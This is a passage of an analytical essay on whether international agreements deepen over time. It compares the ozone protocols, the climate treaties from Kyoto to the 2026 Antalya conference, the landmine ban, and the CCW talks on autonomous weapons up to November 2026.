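Barrett's 1994 model also left out the protocol's trade restrictions. He later credited them with much of the change in governments' incentives, and treated the protocol as a rare example of a treaty that overcame governments' temptation to stay out. If the restrictions made joining worthwhile, wide membership does not imply that the duties were shallow.

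Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, offers a way to study that mechanism. In his model, governments decide in each period whether to join, and each decision can make other governments more or less eager to follow. He estimates these effects from the dates on which countries ratified. If countries mainly wanted to free-ride, each new member should have made the next less likely to join, while trade pressure should have made it more likely. Ratification dates cannot show how much a country would have cut without the treaty, so this approach can explain participation but cannot settle the dispute over depth.

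Another reply is based on the later cuts, since ending CFCs completely meant replacing them in refrigerators and air conditioners as well as in sprays. This argument is better, but it also depends on what governments would have done without the agreements. The European Community had decided to end CFCs by 2000 before the London meeting, and the United States had announced its own deadline of the end of 1995 before the Copenhagen meeting. For those governments, the later agreements partly recorded decisions they had already made, as their proposals had in 1985. Taking part in the protocol may have influenced those decisions, but the text of the new agreements cannot have caused them.

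The later cuts probably required the most change from developing countries. Their CFC use was low but rising, and few had announced a phase-out of their own. Even holding use level would have been a change for them, and a phase-out required much more.

Some estimates of the protocol's success use a more extreme counterfactual. In 2009, a team led by the NASA scientist Paul Newman modelled a world in which nobody regulated CFCs and production of ozone-depleting chemicals grew by 3 per cent a year. In the model, two thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. This shows how much difference the limits made, but the comparison overstates the protocol's depth because the United States had strong reasons to impose limits even without a treaty.

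The sceptics are therefore probably right about the 1987 cuts as they applied to the United States, and partly right about Europe. Their evidence is much less relevant to the phase-out in the rest of the world. Ozone does look like a case of shallow duties that deepened, but members put trade restrictions in the first agreement that contained limits, and added funding and a procedure for handling violations as the limits tightened. A purely transformational strategy would have avoided the restrictions and the penalties.

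### What the convention and its institutions added

The Vienna Convention came into force only in September 1988, a year after governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, so its legal duties cannot explain the protocol. The talks around it probably helped, though. Governments had already resolved to seek a protocol by 1987, so when the ozone hole became news, they did not have to decide whether to negotiate. In 1986, officials, scientists and company experts met at workshops to compare forecasts of CFC use and the cost of controls. Formal negotiations began that December and finished nine months later.

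The protocol then created more powerful institutions than the convention had. It required members to review the controls at least every four years, using expert assessments. One panel covers the science, and another brings in engineers from industry, who can tell governments where companies are ready to replace a chemical. In 1989, the technical experts concluded that nearly all CFC use could feasibly end by 2000, which made it harder for reluctant governments to argue in London that a phase-out was impossible.

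Members can also vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the result binds everyone, including those who voted against. They have always agreed by consensus, but a government that holds out knows the others could outvote it. This voting rule is the opposite of the near-unanimity recommended under the transformational strategy. It allowed members to speed up the CFC phase-out without waiting for every parliament to ratify a new treaty. Frischmann uses the ozone agreements as one of his main examples of institutions that adjust commitments as science and technology change.

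Adding new chemicals is slower because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. VnEconomy's *Thông điệp của Giám đốc Chương trình Môi trường Liên hợp quốc* (2026) reports that 174 of the protocol's 198 members had ratified the Kigali Amendment by September 2026, ten years after its adoption.

### Separating the institutions from cheaper substitutes

The effects of substitutes and institutions are hard to separate because each encouraged the other. If company records show that DuPont and its competitors increased their research budgets after each step in the international talks, the talks deserve some credit for the substitutes, but American law deserves more of it if the budgets followed the EPA's deadlines instead. Government papers could show whether ministers changed their positions after reading the panels' assessments or after hearing from their own chemical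 companies.

The use of CFC-11 in insulating foam suggests that the limits on CFCs prevented some uses that prices alone would have allowed. From about 2013, monitoring stations detected CFC-11 emissions that the official reports did not account for, and scientists traced a large part of them to eastern China. Investigators found foam makers using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Emissions fell again after the evidence became public and China tightened enforcement. Some firms therefore still had a reason to cheat a quarter of a century after substitutes arrived.

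Negotiators left industrial feedstocks, the chemicals that firms use up in making other chemicals, outside the limits because they assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape, according to *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026). Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that the study found that feedstock use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 per cent now escapes, enough to delay recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years. Over the same 24 years, members continued to phase out the controlled uses.

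The contrast suggests that the protocol's limits mattered, but the evidence is imperfect because a factory that needs a chemical as an ingredient may find it harder to replace than a refrigerator maker would. The contrast also cannot show whether governments would have agreed on those limits more slowly without the 1985 convention. A better test of the convention's effect would be a similar pollutant for which governments had the same science and substitutes but no forum in which to meet.

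HFC-23 is a greenhouse gas that escapes during the manufacture of other chemicals. Factories can destroy it cheaply, but scientists still observe more of it in the atmosphere than reported emissions imply, which suggests that a cheap remedy may not be enough. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, members encouraged governments to share atmospheric data voluntarily and asked for more analysis. According to the Ozone Secretariat, members could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations or on stronger measures against illegal trade.

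### The ozone layer in 2026

Members have now phased out 99.5 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances that the protocol controls. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the United Nations Environment Programme sponsor a scientific assessment every four years. The latest full report came out in 2022, and the next is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports the 2022 finding that, if current policies continue, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

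The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence about this trend. The 2025 hole was unusually small, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years, according to the American atmospheric agency NOAA (2026). NOAA attributes the 2026 hole's size to an exceptionally strong ring of winds around Antarctica. The hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if levels of ozone-depleting chemicals had been as high as in 2000, when they peaked.

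Funding for the next stage is shrinking. Before the Kigali meeting, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion from the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029, as KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports. Members agreed on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier contributions, compared with the $965 million they had provided for the previous three years. The amendment's ban on trading HFCs with countries that have not ratified it does not begin until 2033. Until then, the fund is the main material reason for poorer countries among the remaining 24 to join.

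## Climate: from the 1992 convention to the pledges of the Paris Agreement

Diplomats followed the same sequence for climate change as they had for ozone. In 1992 they adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, which, like the Vienna Convention, set up meetings, research and reporting without binding limits. Its objective is to keep greenhouse gases below the level at which they would dangerously disturb the climate. Rich countries also accepted the aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. Several missed this aim, but the wording was so loose that they did not break the treaty by doing so.

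The protocol, adopted in Kyoto in 1997, gave rich countries binding targets for 2008 to 2012, which together would have put their emissions about 5 per cent below 1990 levels. It set no targets for developing countries, whereas the Montreal Protocol had required them to comply too, but ten years later.

### Why Kyoto did not repeat Montreal

Five months before the Kyoto meeting, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that limited American emissions without also limiting those of developing countries in the same period. Bill Clinton's government signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

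Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol and promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below 1990 levels, but its emissions rose far above 1990 levels. In December 2011 its environment minister announced that Canada would withdraw, and said that staying in would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. Kyoto's rules required a country that missed its target to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30 per cent. But a government could escape this penalty by withdrawing, or by refusing a target for the next period, as Japan and Russia did.

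The 36 countries that took part throughout the Kyoto Protocol's first commitment period all complied, although nine of them emitted more than their targets allowed and bought credits to cover the difference. This record is little evidence of how deep the commitments were. Russia, Ukraine and several of their neighbours had lost much of their heavy industry after 1990, so they could meet their targets without any effort and had spare allowances to sell. The same kind of target was a real burden for Japan and Canada.

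Kyoto was therefore a deeper agreement than the 1992 convention, but it lost the largest emitter of the time and never bound those whose emissions were growing fastest. Climate was also a harder problem than ozone. A few companies made CFCs, while coal, oil and gas supplied about four fifths of the world's energy. American officials had calculated that their country would gain from giving up CFCs even if nobody else did, but had no comparable estimate for carbon dioxide. Kyoto also lacked Montreal's trade restrictions, so a country that stayed out lost no exports.

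In Copenhagen in 2009, governments failed to agree on binding targets to succeed those of the Kyoto Protocol and instead invited each country to submit its own target. *The structure of the climate debate* (2016) describes the Paris Agreement of 2015 as completing the shift from twenty years of attempts to negotiate binding targets to a system of "pledge and review".

### How the Paris Agreement works

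The agreement's goal is to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Governments are supposed to work toward that goal through a repeated cycle.

1. Each government writes its own pledge, which the agreement calls a nationally determined contribution. It must submit one and pursue domestic measures aimed at meeting it, but it has no explicit duty to succeed.
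2. Every five years it submits a new pledge, which should go further than the last one and reflect its "highest possible ambition".
3. Every two years it reports its emissions and its progress. Experts review the report, and other governments can ask questions about it.
4. Every five years, governments compare their collective progress with the agreement's goals in a "global stocktake". The first ended in Dubai in 2023, and the next is due in 2028.
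5. A committee of twelve experts deals with governments that, for example, fail to submit a pledge or a report. It can offer advice, recommend a plan or record the failure, but it cannot punish anyone.

With nearly universal membership, soft duties, consensus and no coercion, Paris is the largest test of the transformational strategy so far.

The second step may be less voluntary than governments assumed when they signed. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, gave a unanimous opinion on states' duties concerning climate change. It held that governments are not entirely free to choose what they pledge. Each must exercise due diligence, each new pledge must be more demanding than the last, and the pledges together must be capable of achieving the 1.5°C goal. The court also held that customary law, which binds even states outside the treaties, imposes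 a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate. A state that breaches its duties may have to end the breach, and may owe compensation to another state that can show the breach caused its losses.

The opinion is advisory, but national judges can use it against their own governments, which makes a weak pledge riskier. Neither school says much about this way of deepening an agreement. Judges made the soft language firmer by interpreting it, without anyone renegotiating the text. Governments may or may not emit less as a result.

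### Pledge and review in the laboratory

In *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested whether reviewing pledges makes people contribute more, as it should if peer pressure works. They put 195 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into groups of five. Each player had 5 black chips worth 10 cents each and 15 red chips worth a euro each, and could keep them or contribute them. Every contributed chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, each member lost €20. Above 50, each additional chip reduced the chance of that loss by two percentage points. A group had only 25 black chips, so it could not avoid the loss by contributing those alone.

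Once a group had passed 50, contributing another red chip cost a player €1 and earned him 45 cents, the 5 cents plus 40 cents from a two-percentage-point reduction in the risk of losing €20. The whole group gained €2.25, so the game was a prisoner's dilemma.

The players chose a group target, announced individual pledges and then contributed in two stages. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. In some groups but not others, the players also graded one another on the German school scale of 1 to 6, either after the pledges, between the two stages or at the end.

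In every version, pledges fell short of the target on average, and contributions fell short of the pledges. Grading led players to set higher targets and pledge more, but it had much less effect on what they gave. It worked best when it came at the end, with groups contributing 19 per cent more than those without grading, which reduced the average chance of catastrophe from 84 to 62 per cent. With only ten groups in each of those versions, even this difference narrowly missed the usual thresholds for statistical significance.

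Players who pledged little nearly always gave little, but only some of those who pledged a lot gave a lot. Only 11 of the 39 groups ended with a better than even chance of avoiding the loss. One or two free riders were usually enough to make a group fail, because the other players saw how little the free riders had given and cut their own contributions in the second stage.

The experiment had only one round of pledges, so it could not show whether pledges rise over successive rounds, as the Paris cycle is meant to make them. The players also faced no voters or campaign groups. But they could compare contributions exactly, while governments state their pledges in different forms, such as total emissions or emissions per unit of economic output, which makes a weak pledge easier to hide.

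Lippert and Tremewan (2021), in *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, found a stronger effect under a different rule. Their players met in pairs, and pledges took effect only if both partners accepted them. Otherwise each player kept the value of his original 12 units. If one partner pledged all 12 and the other pledged 6, the generous partner could reject the deal and lose 1.5 units, while the other would lose 7.5. This rule made the pairs better off, and the benefit lasted through all twenty rounds, whereas contributions in such games usually decline.

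The power to reject probably explains much of the difference. A low pledge in Magdeburg led to a bad grade, but in the later experiment it could mean losing the partner's contribution. Under Paris, a government that considers a neighbour's pledge too low can weaken its own, but it cannot stop the neighbour from benefiting from everyone else's cuts. Barrett and Dannenberg wanted governments to keep pledge and review and combine it with other agreements, including the amendment on HFCs that governments adopted in Kigali four months later.

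### What has happened to projected warming

Sachs (2019) observed early on that many members were falling short even of their modest first pledges. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates in its annual Emissions Gap Report how much the world will warm by 2100. The last three reports give these figures.

| Year of report | If governments fulfil their pledges | If current policies continue |
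|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.6–2.8°C | 3.1°C |
| 2025 | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.8°C |
| 2026 | 2.6°C | 2.8°C |

Projected warming was 3 to 3.5°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement, according to Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. The outlook has improved, but changes in methods since 2015 make the size of the improvement uncertain.

According to the University of Oxford's summary of the *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), 0.1°C of the apparent progress in 2025 came from a change in method, and the American withdrawal would cancel another 0.1°C. Governments were supposed to submit pledges for 2035 that year. Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable* reports that only 60 of the 193 parties had submitted or announced one by the end of September. UNEP's head said that the new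 plans "barely move the needle".

More countries have since submitted pledges, bringing the total to about two thirds. If governments carried them out in full, global emissions in 2035 would be 11 to 15 per cent below their 2025 level. According to UNEP's summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), keeping warming below 2°C would take a cut of 24 per cent. Limiting the peak to 1.7 or 1.8°C and returning to 1.5°C by 2100 would take a cut of 45 per cent. UNEP considers it too late to avoid exceeding 1.5°C.

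The difference between the two columns roughly measures how much more the pledges require than governments are already doing. In 2026 it is 0.2°C, about half of what it was a year or two earlier. Almost all of that drop comes from a change in UNEP's calculations, not from stronger policies. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) explains that UNEP replaced the American pledge in them with the country's current policies.

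The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. Donald Trump announced the first withdrawal in 2017, it took effect in November 2020, and the country rejoined under Joe Biden three months later. Trump ordered the second on returning to office, and it took effect in January 2026. That month he also ordered the country's withdrawal from the 1992 convention. Members can leave the agreement without sanction, so although each five-yearly pledge is meant to build on the previous one, a newly elected government can drop its country's pledge altogether. American emissions grew by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026), which cites rising demand for electricity and a revival of coal power.

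### Cheaper solar power, wind and batteries

Emissions have kept growing since the Paris Agreement, but more slowly. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) puts the average growth rate at 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015 and 0.8 per cent since 2016. It also reports that governments and firms have built solar and wind power faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, that fossil fuels have grown less than forecasters expected ten years ago, and that there is evidence of climate policies reducing emissions.

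Falling prices explain much of this. Solar electricity and battery packs became about 90 per cent cheaper between 2010 and the early 2020s, and wind power also became much cheaper. A government that promises to build solar farms because they are the cheapest source of electricity is promising something it would probably do anyway. A more ambitious pledge may therefore be no deeper than the one before it.

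Much of the fall in solar prices came before 2015, so the Paris Agreement cannot have caused that part. Germany did more than most countries to start the fall. From 2000 its government guaranteed high prices for solar power, and Chinese companies built large factories to meet the demand. The older treaties may have helped a little, since Germany had a Kyoto target to meet. But Germany also had a Green party in government and a strong movement against nuclear power, and it had begun paying for renewable electricity before the 1992 convention.

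UNEP gives Paris more credit. Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025) reports UNEP's claim that the agreement played a key role in lowering projected warming and encouraging renewable energy. The claim is plausible because a company deciding whether to build a battery factory cares whether many governments plan to phase out petrol cars, and the pledges gave it some evidence that they did. The effect is hard to quantify, though, because nobody knows how many factories the same companies would have built without the agreement.

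*A Strategy for International Climate Negotiations*, an advocacy page, argues that the United Nations deserves no credit. China accounted for 89 per cent of the growth in world coal use between 1990 and 2011, but by 2014 its coal use had almost stopped growing. The page attributes the slowdown to public anger about smog and argues that China just wrote it into its Paris pledge. This is a fair warning that a pledge may record a change already under way, but China's coal use later rose to new records, so the pause of 2014 cannot explain most of the improvement since.

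The market seems to have affected American coal power more than membership in the Paris Agreement did. Gas and wind power were cheaper, so coal-fired generation kept shrinking throughout Trump's first term, even though he had announced that the country would leave the agreement. It grew again in 2025, when demand for electricity rose. Progress has been slow in steel, cement and aviation, which many of the same pledges cover but where clean methods still cost more. If the pledges alone were driving change, the gap between these industries and electricity should be smaller.

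### Agreements that build their own supporters

The strongest defence of Paris is that prices matter but cooperation can change them. In *Catalytic Cooperation*, Hale (2020) disputes the usual description of climate change as a free-riding problem because it leaves out three features. A country that cuts emissions often gains private benefits as well, such as cleaner air or a new industry. Countries differ in how much they want to act. Action also has increasing returns, because each country that adopts a technology makes it cheaper or easier for the next.

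An example with invented numbers shows how these features work together. Suppose four countries value a clean power programme at 9, 7, 5 and 3, and the programme costs 8. Only the first country adopts it at that cost. If each adoption lowers the cost by 2, the second country faces a cost of 6 and adopts, the third faces 4 and the fourth faces 2. All four adopt the programme without threats or any change in how much they value it. But if each adoption lowers the cost by only 0.5, the second country faces a cost of 7.5 and refuses, so the process stops after the first adoption.

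The main difficulty in such cases is getting somebody to start. If the keenest country valued the programme at 7 instead of 9, no country would act, but a subsidy of slightly more than 1 would start the whole sequence. In an earlier version of the argument, Hale (2018) calls institutions that do this "catalytic". They promote cooperation by changing what members want over time, rather than by making their commitments more credible. Self-set pledges suit this purpose because willing governments can go ahead while reluctant ones stay in the agreement with weak pledges until costs fall.

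This theory responds directly to the 1996 tariff model, in which payoffs never change. It is also more precise than the general hope that members will learn to want deeper cooperation, because it identifies a condition for deepening, which is that costs fall as more countries act. Solar power and batteries fit this condition well. Where costs hardly fall, the theory gives no reason to expect deepening.

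Countries can also adopt the new technology without giving up the old one. Fossil fuel emissions rose slightly in 2025 even as solar power boomed. Success also creates opponents. In *The Paris agreement survived the Trump administration. What happens now?*, Hale expects climate politics to become more "existential" as fossil fuel industries, and the countries that depend on them, fight to survive. He acknowledges that the agreement has no means of coercing them, and reports calls to supplement it with cooperation in sectors such as steel and shipping and with changes to trade law.

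Charles Sabel, a law professor, and David Victor, a political scientist, are less supportive of the Paris Agreement. In their 2022 book *Fixing the Climate*, they argue that nobody knows in advance how to decarbonize most industries, so detailed targets are largely guesses. They would begin with small groups of governments and firms that set a provisional goal, try different methods, compare the results often and revise the goal. Their model is the Montreal Protocol, which has panels of engineers from industry. They consider the climate talks, which operate by consensus, poorly suited to such work.

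Sabel and Victor would also threaten those who refuse to take part with a penalty, such as losing access to a market, severe enough to make joining the experiments look better. Their proposal combines the managerial school's interest in learning with enforcement in the wide sense, and it starts with the willing, as Downs recommends.

The European Union has begun to apply this kind of pressure outside the treaty. From 2026, its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism charges importers for the carbon emitted in making goods such as steel, cement and aluminium. Turkey, which exports a great deal to Europe, passed a law in 2025 to create its own carbon market, partly because of the charge. Many developing countries object that the Union is imposing its policy on poorer trading partners. The members of the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, agreed on trade restrictions together and soon afterwards set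 up a fund for poorer countries.

### The Antalya conference

Members of the convention never adopted a rule for voting on matters of substance, so they decide by consensus. In November 2026, the need for consensus prevented their annual conference in Antalya, Turkey, from adopting its main political text. Governments had agreed in Dubai in 2023 to call for a transition away from fossil fuels. The Antalya draft did not explicitly mention fossil fuels, and the European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected it, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026).

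Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union and report that many developing countries were willing to adopt the text despite its weakness on finance. Whoever was responsible, some of the most ambitious governments blocked a weak text because they preferred no statement to one that retreated from Dubai. Critics of near-unanimity usually worry instead that reluctant states will block a strong text.

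Governments agreed on 36 other items, by the conference presidency's count, but not on the programme for faster emission cuts, guidance for future pledges or how the convention should take decisions. All three return to the agenda next year. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) found more movement outside the negotiations, where growing coalitions promoted plans to move away from fossil fuels. About 80 countries also signed up to a global target of meeting 35 per cent of final energy use with electricity by 2035, which they could do without the other countries' consent.

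## Landmines and autonomous weapons: one framework convention, two outcomes

Arms negotiators in Geneva work under the same consensus rule that blocked the Antalya text. Their forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which governments adopted in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. It is a framework convention that sets its limits on weapons in separate protocols, and a state can join by accepting only two of them. The protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among other weapons, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

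Members adopt new protocols by consensus, so any of the current 128 can block one. They still agreed in 1995 to ban laser weapons that cause permanent blindness, before any army had come to rely on them. Anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them, were harder to ban because armies already had many millions of them.

### The same mine under two treaties

The 1980 protocol on mines banned armies from directing mines at civilians and required them to record the location of pre-planned minefields. It did not cover civil wars, in which fighters laid many of the mines that later killed farmers and children in Cambodia, Angola and Mozambique. By the early 1990s, aid agencies estimated that mines killed or injured more than 20,000 people a year.

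Members tightened the protocol in May 1996. They extended it to civil wars, required every anti-personnel mine to be detectable with ordinary metal detectors, and required mines outside fenced and guarded areas to destroy or deactivate themselves. But governments could delay complying with the detection and self-destruction rules for nine years, and they could keep making, storing and laying mines. The revision required little change from the United States, which already had self-destructing mines, and more from China and Russia, which had large stocks of older types.

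Many governments and campaign groups had wanted a ban. In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited states to return to Ottawa fourteen months later to sign one. Supporters negotiated the text outside the CCW, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. When the United States asked for exceptions, including one for its mines in Korea, the others refused. In December 1997, 122 states signed, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not.

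Countries that join the ban may not use, make, store or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten years, which they can extend, to clear their land. Together they have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines, and about thirty countries have finished clearing. Recorded casualties worldwide fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 3,500 in 2013. These counts, which include casualties from other explosives left behind by wars, rose again with the fighting in Syria, Yemen, Myanmar and Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the ban between December 2025 and February 2026 because they want mines to defend themselves against a possible Russian attack.

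The 1996 protocol set modest limits on landmines that the military powers accepted, while a separate treaty banned the weapons and those powers refused to join. Even without them, more than 160 states joined the ban, compared with just over 100 for the protocol.

CCW members have not tightened the convention's modest limits on anti-personnel mines since 1996, and they have not agreed on new rules for other mines, such as those that destroy vehicles. In a statement to the 2021 review conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that members had failed "again" to act on these other mines, despite long-standing and well-documented harm to civilians (ICRC 2021).

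The ban changed more for some members than for others. Belgium had outlawed anti-personnel mines in 1995, so signing required nothing new of it. Ukraine, which joined later, had to plan to destroy millions of stored mines. The countries Downs had in mind had mines in their own soil and gained from clearing them whether or not others joined.

The enforcement school still has to explain why the ban contains demanding duties but almost no penalties. Members report on their progress and can send experts to investigate a suspected violation, though they have never done so. The most likely explanation is that most members had little use for mines and so little temptation to cheat. The five departures fit this explanation, since those states left when they came to value mines more and faced no penalty for leaving.

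Countries outside the mine ban changed their behaviour only in part. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, before the ban, and has not used them on a large scale since the Gulf War of 1991. But in 2024 it agreed to supply them to Ukraine, a party to the ban. Russia has laid vast numbers of them in Ukraine.

The shallow forum contributed to the ban in one respect, because the meetings to revise the protocol brought together the diplomats and campaigners who then organised the separate treaty. But they deepened the rules by leaving the forum, and the most militarily important states did not join the treaty.

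### From a discussion in 2013 to a draft text in 2026

An autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without anyone approving the strike. A person activates it, but may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Some use AI, while others rely on simpler sensors.

In an interview with Goldberg, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation traces the talks to a 2013 report by Christof Heyns, a United Nations human rights investigator. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, CCW members asked their chair later that year to hold an informal meeting of experts. The mandates for the talks have since grown more ambitious.

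| Year | What CCW members agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Discuss the subject informally |
| 2016 | Set up a formal group of government experts |
| 2019 | Endorse eleven non-binding principles |
| 2021 | Consider proposals for possible measures during ten days of meetings |
| 2023 | Formulate elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding |
| 2026 | Develop an instrument by 2028, again without deciding |

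The 2019 principles affirm that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that states should review the legality of new weapons. They also include a warning against hampering peaceful uses of the technology. Because they mostly restate existing law, a government could endorse them without changing its weapons programme.

After 2023 the expert group spent thirty days in formal meetings on a shared draft. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still meets this definition if a person described the target in advance.

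The draft has two tiers. The first prohibits, among other things, inherently indiscriminate weapons and the use of any autonomous weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. The second allows other autonomous weapons under human judgement and control. States should, for instance, limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own. They should also ensure that they can switch the weapon off in time.

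Most of the draft's prohibitions cover conduct that is already illegal, so it was shallow even before the group finished it. The practical limits could have changed how armies operate, but the draft uses "should" for them, which makes them recommendations.

The group adopted the final text by consensus on 4 September 2026, after several delegations had weakened it. Austria complained the following week that a few states had introduced "fundamental changes" at the last minute. Brazil said the group had removed references to reliability, predictability and traceability, and had dropped the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Both statements appear in an automatic transcript of the preparatory meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. RBC-Ukraine's *Россия не сняла возражений* reports that the American and Russian delegations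 spent about fifteen hours amending the text and removed a requirement that a person check targets preselected by AI before a strike.

### The review conference of November 2026

CCW members hold a review conference every five years. Before the latest one, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. The seven wanted a treaty within a year, according to RBC-Ukraine, citing *The Guardian*. Campaigners asked for the same timetable in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

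In October, 163 states voted in a General Assembly committee for a resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China was among nine that abstained, as The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'* reports. Five opponents cannot defeat a resolution supported by 163 states in the General Assembly, but a single opponent can block a proposal in the CCW.

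Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by objecting to the role of observers, who included the European Union and campaign groups. The United States proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines, according to KIOS's *Killer robots* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the new mandate, so members agreed to "develop" an instrument instead. Members finished after 4 a.m. on 21 November. The expert group now has two years to write the instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding.

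Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, complained of a "watered-down mandate". A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026).

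Nakamitsu is right that the mandate is stronger than the one from 2023, since the group must now produce an instrument, not just list its possible contents. But the members have not accepted any new duties in thirteen years, and the states that resisted in November can also block the result in 2028.

### Whether the talks changed any military power's position

The United States has preferred voluntary guidance under presidents of both parties. It proposed a non-binding code of conduct in 2021 under Joe Biden (Human Rights Watch, 2021) and made much the same proposal in 2026 under Donald Trump. Its votes in the General Assembly have shifted from support to opposition, though the resolutions have also become more demanding. It supported a 2023 resolution that asked for a report on states' views and opposed the 2026 resolution that called for negotiations.

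Russia has moved even less. In 2021 it and other opponents kept the expert group from submitting a report, according to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*. In 2023 it held up the rules of procedure for more than a day, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*. At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, its delegate said Russia's position "remains unchanged". He saw no convincing case for new restrictions and thought autonomous weapons had big advantages.

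The United States and Russia did accept new vocabulary. At a 2025 session, they and Israel objected to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. A year later they joined a consensus on a text about control and human judgement, and the American delegate praised it as a critical advance. But the Russian delegate added that each state should choose its own forms of control, and a government that can do that has given up very little.

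China's position is less clear. In 2018 it told the other members that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that the ban would have covered few real systems. For example, the definition included only weapons that nobody could switch off. In 2026 China abstained in the General Assembly, yet RBC-Ukraine lists it among the states that supported a new protocol or were ready to support one. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher quoted in The Straits Times, calls this a "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

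The clearest movement came from France and Germany. In 2017 they proposed a non-binding political declaration. By November 2025 they were among the sponsors of CCW (2025), a joint paper in which more than forty states said they were ready to negotiate. Sources disagree about how far the two have moved. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* lists them among the states that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules, while RBC-Ukraine says they opposed new binding law. The two countries may have wanted negotiations but been willing to accept a non-binding result. In September, France said it could support a mandate to negotiate but would work towards any mandate that all members could accept. The talks may have influenced them, but German politics also changed. The coalition that took office in 2021 had promised to seek a binding ban, as News' *No clear mandate for negotiations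 on outlawing killer robots* (2021) noted.

Military incentives explain the American and Russian record better than a lack of discussion. Autonomy has become more valuable during the talks. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, and a drone that can finish an attack by itself is less vulnerable. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* describes American leaders as eager for unrestricted access to AI weapons and China as ahead in some areas.

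If this were an assurance game, we might expect the reluctant powers to ask how they could check on their rivals. Russia instead says that it does not need new rules and expects to benefit from the weapons, which sounds more like a prisoner's dilemma. But governments don't always give their real reasons, and checking would be difficult anyway, because an inspector who examines a drone cannot easily tell whether its software will wait for a person's approval.

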